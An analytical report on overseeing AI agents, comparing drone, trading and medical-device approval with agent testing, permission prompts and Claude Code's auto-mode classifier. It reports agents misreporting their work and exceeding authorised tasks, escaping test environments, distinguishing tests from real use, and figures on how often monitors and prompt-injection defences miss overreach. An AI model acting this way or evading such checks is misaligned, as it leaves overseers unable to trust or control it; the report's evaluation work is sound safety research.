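Commercial drone pilots in the United States need permission to fly in the controlled airspace around airports. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to handle each request by hand, which could take months. In 2017 the agency began introducing an automated system called the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC).

Under the FAA's procedures, air traffic staff first divide the airspace around an airport into cells about a mile across. For each cell they set a height, from zero to 400 feet, below which a drone can fly without further safety analysis. A pilot then enters a place, time and height in an app. The software compares these with the map and with any temporary flight bans, and usually answers within seconds. If a commercial pilot wants to fly higher than the cell allows, but no higher than 400 feet, a person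 reviews the request.

The staff therefore judge each cell once and use that judgement for thousands of flights. The FAA also certifies the pilot after a test and registers the drone. During flight, most drones must broadcast their identity and position. Commercial pilots must also report accidents that cause serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property.

In January 2025 a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. According to the US Attorney's Office, the pilot had flown despite a temporary ban and lost sight of the drone. LAANC can refuse permission, but it can't keep a drone on the ground. Agents are easier to control than drones if the approval gate holds the credentials they need. For example, an agent that skips approval can't make a payment without the payment key.

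The comparison is less helpful in other respects. Air traffic staff can judge most of the danger to other aircraft from the few numbers in a flight request, but an email's recipient, time and length are little help in judging whether it leaks a client's finances. Staff could also draw the map in advance because they knew where planes fly, and there is no such map of what agents do. LAANC checks each request separately and leaves pilots to avoid other drones, so an equivalent system for agents would miss harm that arises only from a combination of permitted actions.

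### Trading: limits on every order

Trading algorithms come closest to AI agents in speed and volume. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule in 2010, which requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to put automatic limits between its systems and the market. The SEC doesn't approve each algorithm before use.

The broker sets the limits in advance, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls meet the rule. Software then checks each order before it goes out, without a person approving it. The order must not take the firm or a customer over a limit on credit or capital, its price and size must be reasonable, and it must not appear to be a duplicate. Surveillance staff must receive reports of the trades immediately afterwards.

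Knight Capital, a large American broker, was already subject to the rule when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched this function on, so when the market opened, customers' orders activated it. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the rest.

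While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. These resulted in over four million trades in 154 stocks, or some 1,500 a second, and losses were roughly $10 million a minute. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but this activated the old function on those too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to an automatic control that could stop the firm's orders. A monitoring tool displayed the positions but raised no alarm, so staff had to notice the problem themselves. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million. The failure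 was partly in approval, because nobody checked the installation, and partly in runtime oversight, because the $2 million limit couldn't stop orders.

According to the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 final notice, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares in May 2022 created a basket worth $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it outright. The rest triggered a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss it without reading the others. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. This is only one case, but in it a simple limit did more than a long permission prompt.

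Trading limits carry over well to agents that spend money. The bank can cap each payment, the total per hour and the total for all 3,000 instances, and Terminal 3's payroll ceiling already works in much the same way. The limits carry over poorly to most other actions. Software can add up the exposure of a thousand trading algorithms in dollars because every order has a price and a quantity, but a deleted folder, a rude letter and a disclosed illness have no common unit. A broker also controls the few connections through which its orders reach the exchange, while an agent with a browser can act through any website it can reach.

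### Agents that can do almost anything

All three industries made approval scale by reducing each decision to something software can check: test results for the medical company, a place and height for the drone pilot, and an amount for the broker. An agent whose main tool is a whole computer can do anything a person could do with a keyboard and mouse, and most of those actions can't be reduced to entries on a form.

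People at work also face limits that nobody has written down. *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (Duet, 2026) argues that agents lack these limits, so an organisation has to supply them from outside. A bank clerk told to clear a backlog of applications knows not to reject them all. An agent might do so if the bank hadn't thought to forbid it, because each individual rejection would be a permitted action.

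In a subtler example from 虎嗅网, an agent that is allowed to look up customer information combines several records and infers something it shouldn't disclose. Restricting which records the agent can read would prevent this only if the restriction also stopped the agent from doing its job.

A deployer can still make part of an open-ended agent's work resemble the three precedents. It could let the agent read and plan freely, but require it to make payments, delete files and send messages through separate tools with fixed fields for the amount, folder or recipient. Software could then enforce limits on those fields and send the few cases outside them to a person. This would control how much the agent pays and whom it writes to, but not what it writes or what the programs it writes do, which is a large gap for coding agents.

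## Whether tests before release predict what agents do

An approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have a dangerous habit, such as paying out money without checking who asked for it. If tests before release find 60 of them, the other 40 remain among the 940 approved agents, and the share with the habit falls from 10% to 4.3%. If the tests find only 10, the share falls only to 9.1%. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about which case is closer to the truth.

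The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the sceptics some support. More than 100 experts prepared it, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. They write that evaluations before deployment are inadequate because some problems, such as a system's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. They also write that systematic tests of agents' reliability are limited and unstandardised.

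### What a test leaves out

A benchmark scores an agent on a fixed set of tasks, which cover a small part of what it might do at work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes the behaviours that matter where an agent works from those that evaluators have adequately examined. The gap can widen even if the model stays the same. For example, if the bank connects its agent to a payment system that was absent from the test, the agent can do things that the test did not cover.

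The same paper distinguishes a model's ability to do something from its propensity to do it. A test may show that a model can break into a server, but that is poor evidence about whether an agent using that model will try to do so while opening accounts.

Results also depend on how testers run the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results in one format don't predict the size of the difference. The paper concludes that testing a model on its own gives an inaccurate picture of how safe it will be when it runs as an agent. The laboratory can't solve this by testing every possible agent, because a vendor choosing from twenty optional tools could assemble about a million sets (2²⁰). But the bank uses only one of those sets, so it can test that one.

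The product may change after release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model, on 3 September 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card, the document that describes its tests and risks, to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the same model. A customer who had read only the original card would not have known about them. A week before adding the appendix, OpenAI had also updated some of its alignment tests and published the model's results on the new versions.

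Tests of a single agent can't show what happens when many agents interact. Some researchers worry that agents will collude or all fail in the same way, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence as limited. At the bank, 3,000 instances that each misread 1% of identity documents at random would make about 30 mistakes on Monday. If they all misread the same new passport design, they might make no mistakes for months and then hundreds in a day, with the same average error rate.

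AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

### A pass can hide a mistake

Most agent benchmarks check only the final result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows that reading the full record of each run can reveal problems this check misses, such as an agent finding the answer online or charging a customer the wrong amount while completing a task. The paper also cites a study of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed.

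Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer, consults a database and has to follow the airline's policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had other models judge whether the grading was fair, and then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 contained errors. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, nine had expected answers that contradicted the policy, and eight had faults in the database or the grading.

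The usual score for this benchmark is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. When Kirgis and colleagues left out the flawed tasks, the average across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the published scores had understated the agents' performance by about half. Those averages correspond to about 10.4 tasks out of 50 and 10 out of 25, which means the agents had consistently passed almost none of the flawed tasks.

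But the corrected scores could still make an agent look safer than it was. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, yet GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but a bank that chose between them on the overall score would have missed this difference, and fraudsters would soon have discovered it.

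Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to examine these records routinely. They accept that the models judging the records also make mistakes, but argue that recognising a particular kind of behaviour in a record is easier than carrying out the task. If they are right, the logs that companies need for runtime oversight would also improve tests before release.

### The same task, five times

A single score also can't show whether an agent would handle the same application the same way again. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of applications correctly. One always fails on applicants with foreign documents, who make up 10% of the total, and the other fails at random 10% of the time. If each agent processes every application five times, the first gets 90% of them right every time and the second only 59% (0.9⁵). The bank could use the first agent and send foreign documents to its staff, but it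 couldn't tell in advance which applications the second would get wrong.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of difference in 15 models. They used 26 tasks from τ-Bench Airline that an earlier study had identified as sound, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

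The consistency score for each task was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four out of five attempts scores 0.36.

Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The overall reliability measure, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent estimates its chance of success, improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

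The newest leading models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, and test it again as conditions change. However, they used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and did not test deliberate attacks.

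Neither team followed an agent from its test into a workplace. Their results show that test scores can mislead, but not how often an approved agent goes wrong as a result.

### Tests that changed a release

In 2026, tests before release changed what OpenAI and Anthropic offered to customers. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computer systems. In early August, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI slowed the model's development, expanded the tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

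In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company concluded after further evaluations that the model had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, the evidence came from public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, and included a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from software flaws. The benchmark has no harder tasks, so a perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do.

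OpenAI still released the model two days later, with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might also flag legitimate work.

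Anthropic had already called off the launch of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April because it was good at finding software flaws. In June it released a derived version under tighter restrictions. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, which draws on the news agency AFP, gives this reason for the cancelled launch but no test scores. In both cases the companies tested what a model could do and then restricted who could use that ability.

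The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more interesting because it was about the model's conduct. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, but confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the release. In some internal tests, the model did not accurately report what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which press reports did not name.

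This is good evidence that tests can find bad conduct before it harms customers, but weaker evidence that they can predict how much bad conduct there will be. OpenAI only had to decide that the new model was worse than the old one, which is easier than estimating how often it would exceed its authority at a particular company. Customers never received the model, so nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour in use. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution, because its agents had escaped from test environments that summer.

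The same tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The right balance depends on the workplace. A programmer may want an agent to try another route when a tool fails, while the bank would rather it stopped and asked, so a laboratory can't fully satisfy both with one standard for all customers.

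### Failures after approval in medicine

Medicine has public records of approvals and recalls, so researchers can count how many approved AI products later needed correction or withdrawal. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months of approval.

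| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |
| All devices | 903 | 43 | 4.8% |

Devices without a clinical study were therefore three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. Part of that difference may come from the kind of device. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. After adjusting for this and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it had none. The ranges around these estimates overlap widely. For devices with missing information, the adjusted risk was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range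 is 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a clearer link. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, and the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation (range 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other.

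Recalls are an imperfect measure of failure, because a device whose errors nobody notices stays on the market, and Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls. The approvals also often rested on little evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that most of these devices reached the market through a procedure that requires only "substantial equivalence" to an existing product. Of the 13 recalled devices that had a reported study, only four had details of the study's design, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The recall rate of about 5% therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents would fail after a stricter review.

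The finding most relevant to agents may be that manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, compared with 31 of the other 872. The reports may have prompted some of those recalls rather than predicted them. But Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems can arise when people use a device in conditions unlike those of its original setting, and the same could happen when the bank gives its agent a new type of customer. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would combine approval with evidence from use.

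### What tests can settle

Tests are most useful when they show that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model finds and exploits an unknown flaw during a test, any agent that runs on it may be able to do the same. Type approval requires this kind of evidence.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which cyber agents kept improving as testers let them process far more text, and other work in which supplying a missing tool often raised scores by more than 10%. A model that fails may have had too little time or the wrong tools. A regulator can have more confidence in a failure if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, but it should treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

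Tests of conduct can weed out models that are clearly worse than others, as OpenAI's did. They can't establish how often an agent will overpay, discriminate or disclose a client's data at a given bank, because that depends on the bank's tools, its instructions, its customers and the people trying to cheat it. The bank can reduce the uncertainty by repeatedly testing its own version of the agent on past applications and with staff posing as dishonest customers. It still needs records from actual use to find out whether the tests predicted the agent's behavior correctly.

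### A study that would measure the gap

Researchers could measure how well tests predict behaviour in use by comparing predicted and actual rates of violations. They would recruit organisations that were about to deploy agents, test each agent with the tools and instructions it would have at work, and record the expected rate of each kind of violation before launch. Kirgis and colleagues argue that deployers know best which failures matter in their work, so these organisations should help define the violations. After launch, the researchers would draw a random sample of real cases from the logs. Graders who didn't know the predictions would judge the test runs and the real cases by the same rules. The researchers would repeat the process whenever the model, tools or instructions changed.

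Organisations normally don't deploy agents that fail their tests, so the study would include only the ones that passed. To find out whether the tests also reject good agents, the researchers could run the rejected ones on copies of real applications without letting their actions take effect.

The number of cases needed depends on how rare violations are. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of test cases and 2% of real ones. The study would need about 2,300 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The bank processes more applications than that on its busy Monday. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, the study would need about 23,500 of each. At ten minutes per case, grading all 47,000 would take about 7,800 hours, or a year's work for four people. A large bank or a regulator could afford this, but the result would apply to only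 one agent in one workplace. Researchers would need dozens of such comparisons to learn how well tests predict agents' behavior in general.

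## Whether people or automated checks catch dangerous actions

Tests before release miss some dangerous behaviour, so a person or an automated check has to catch the resulting actions before they take effect. In August 2026 Anthropic published a large comparison of human and automated checks when it made an automated check the default on several Claude Code plans. Claude Code had normally asked its user to approve commands. In the new default, auto mode, a classifier instead examines actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. By mid-November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

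### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use the agent for coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The classifier judged the same commands.

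The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They refused 6, which suggests that people and software find some of the same commands hard to judge.

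Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Part of the drop may be because testers who approve everything at a glance reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read each one. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the drop also fits earlier research on security warnings, which found that people pay less attention to repeated ones.

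### Testers with nothing to lose

Allowing for sampling error with 1,053 testers, the true human rate under these conditions is probably between 11.5% and 15.7%. It is less clear how well the conditions represent real work. The testers had no stake in the code, and approving a bad command had no consequences for them. An engineer who might delete an employer's database would presumably read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual.

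Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also benefits from the result, because an agent that stops less often can do more paid work. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the company's site, that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made the classifier's job easier. Many harmful actions look reasonable until one asks what the user wanted. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for 52 real cases in which an agent went further than an employee intended. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Some of the 52 cases were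 included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch such actions. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People did much better in a preregistered experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome and 30 of the 34 people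 in this group approved. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68%.

Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. A reviewer handling requests all day at the bank would be in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers.

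### Prompts that users switch off

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most prompts are about safe commands. A high approval rate can also occur without boredom, since the automated check in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

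Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead automatically. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt was too uninformative to help, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. So in most of the 105 cases, the user had opted out of reading prompts, rather than reading one and misjudging it.

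People who opt out of approving each action may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong.

### Asking less often about more

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting it. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people review better when an agent asks for approval less often and each request covers more of the task.

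There are other explanations. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% figure does not measure how often users catch danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also points out that most approval prompts in commercial products show one line of raw command, while plans and previews of file edits explain much more. Users might reject more single requests if those were equally clear.

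Yan's experiment gives some evidence that fewer prompts do not help people catch more overreaching actions. For a second group, a model reviewed the 18 actions first. It let eight run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group asked about all 18. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions.

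The sessions were probably too short to tire people much, so showing fewer prompts could do little to reduce fatigue. But the second group's results show that an automated check can detect every overreaching action and still offer weak protection if a person then decides whether to allow it. The prompts described each action neutrally, and a clear warning might have worked better.

People can also miss problems when they review a larger piece of work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised agents on tasks whose results contained hidden defects. They found and fixed the defect in 10 of 36 cases (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Many reran the example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. The improvement between rounds suggests that people can learn to supervise agents better, although the sample is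 small.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

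Users chose their own mode, which could explain much of the difference. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work where mistakes are serious.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, and caught all the serious harm in both, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be 0.063% for manual mode and 0.072% for auto mode. Auto mode would then look slightly worse. The model that graded the sessions could also make mistakes, particularly about what a user had "explicitly" asked for. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode would provide much stronger evidence.

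### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what the system is doing. The operator then has to take over in rare and difficult cases, with less skill than before.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They count approval fatigue as part of this, but the loss of skill may last longer, because a tired reviewer recovers after a break. A credit officer at the bank who spends two years approving an agent's judgements may lose the ability to assess an unusual application. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the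 agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

Most of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from people using chatbots and from developers' accounts of their own work. Anthropic's experiment lasted one session per tester, so it is evidence about fatigue but not about skills lost over years. Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user a result to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan that the user must keep in mind. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the second round of *Looks Fine to Me* gives some reason to think they can.

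Adaptation is harder because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer handles 480 a day, the reviewer will see a dangerous one about once every 21 working days. Like the World Economic Forum, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors for reviewers to find. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. An employer could check whether review times are falling while the approval rate stays the same. But they acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may start adjusting their work to score well on the measure.

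### Outside tests of the checks

Automated checks don't tire, but how many dangerous actions they catch depends heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not, and assessed 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode's check missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Among only the actions it examined, the check missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

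Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's published rates to testing a different kind of case. They also tested an earlier version than the August experiment did. Nobody asked people to judge the same actions, so human reviewers might have done no better. But a bank's instructions to its agents will sometimes be ambiguous, and the bank shouldn't assume an 89% catch rate in those cases.

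Tests of deliberate attacks gave better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, worked with Anthropic to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo's final tests included attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the test had only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If every run of a scenario gave the same result, the test would rule out success rates above about 4%, rather than 0.4%. Without the classifier, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models, so the test mostly measured how well the models resisted on their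 own. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher, Rehberger, later succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

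OpenAI's published results for Codex are close to Anthropic's. OpenAI's check denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the check does not guarantee security, and that a model that strategically hid its intentions could make requests that look harmless.

Other checks have had weaker results. *OSGuard* (2026) tested models as checks on agents that operate a computer. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of cases a check catches with the share of its alarms that are right, where 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.76 on unsafe actions. On runs to which the researchers had added risks, no model averaged more than 0.48 across the categories of action. The check in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) raised false alarms in only 0.5% of cases but corrected 19.9% of the agents' failures. Many of those failures were ordinary mistakes, such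 as not using a required tool, so the result doesn't show how often the check would miss dangerous actions.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and 100 of them are dangerous. An automated check that misses 11% of dangerous actions would let 11 through, while people who catch 13.6% would let about 86 through.

The check also stops harmless actions. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. At a slightly higher assumed rate of 0.5%, the check would block about 5,000 harmless actions a day. The share of blocks that are justified is

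dangerous actions blocked ÷ all actions blocked = 89 ÷ (89 + 5,000) ≈ 1.7%

This share depends mostly on how common dangerous actions are:

| Dangerous actions per million | Missed by the check | Missed by people | Harmless actions the check blocks | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 11 | 86 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 110 | 864 | 5,000 | 15% |
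| 10,000 | 1,100 | 8,640 | 4,950 | 64% |

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more dangerous actions. The classifier in auto mode, like Anthropic's content classifiers, sends only suspicious cases to a slower second stage. The first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overreach. The second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In a million actions with 100 dangerous ones, the second stage would prevent about 81,000 false alarms but let through about ten more dangerous actions.

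False alarms also won't be spread evenly. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 harmless cases that its check had wrongly classified as unsafe. In 43.6% of them, an agent had used a sensitive tool legitimately, and in another 25.7% it had safely handled something suspicious. The bank's agents use sensitive tools all day, so its false-alarm rate could be well above 0.5%.

The result therefore depends heavily on what the company does with blocked actions. If it sent all 5,089 to people, at a minute each, the reviews would take about 85 hours a day, and only one in 57 actions would be dangerous. If reviewers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they would stop 12 of the 89 and approve the other 77. Including the 11 that the check missed, 88 dangerous actions would go through, slightly more than if people had reviewed everything. Reviewers would probably do better if they knew that software had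 flagged an action, but Yan's participants still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had sent them.

Auto mode avoids most of these reviews by keeping the block in place and letting the agent look for a safer way to do the task. If the agent can't find one, it can ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the check in Codex reviewed 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

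A company can still require a person to approve some actions. Evan Magnussen, who manages the engineering platform at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode never to approve messages to other people on its own. That works for an engineer whose agent occasionally sends an email, but the bank's agents send far too many for people to approve each one.

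## Whether harm can be stopped in time

Some dangerous actions will get past every check, and oversight can then only limit the damage. It prevents lasting harm if

D + S < R

where D is the time from the action until a person or a system detects it, S is the time from detection until someone stops the harm, and R is the time from the action until the harm becomes irreversible. Some losses also grow by the minute, as Knight Capital's did, so a shorter D + S helps even when it is too late to prevent all of the damage.

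### A file, a secret and a payment

Suppose the bank's agent deletes a client's file by mistake. If the bank keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, R is about 30 days, and someone who checks the logs weekly will notice in time. But any changes made to the file since the last backup are lost immediately, and if the agent also has permission to delete backups, the whole file may be lost.

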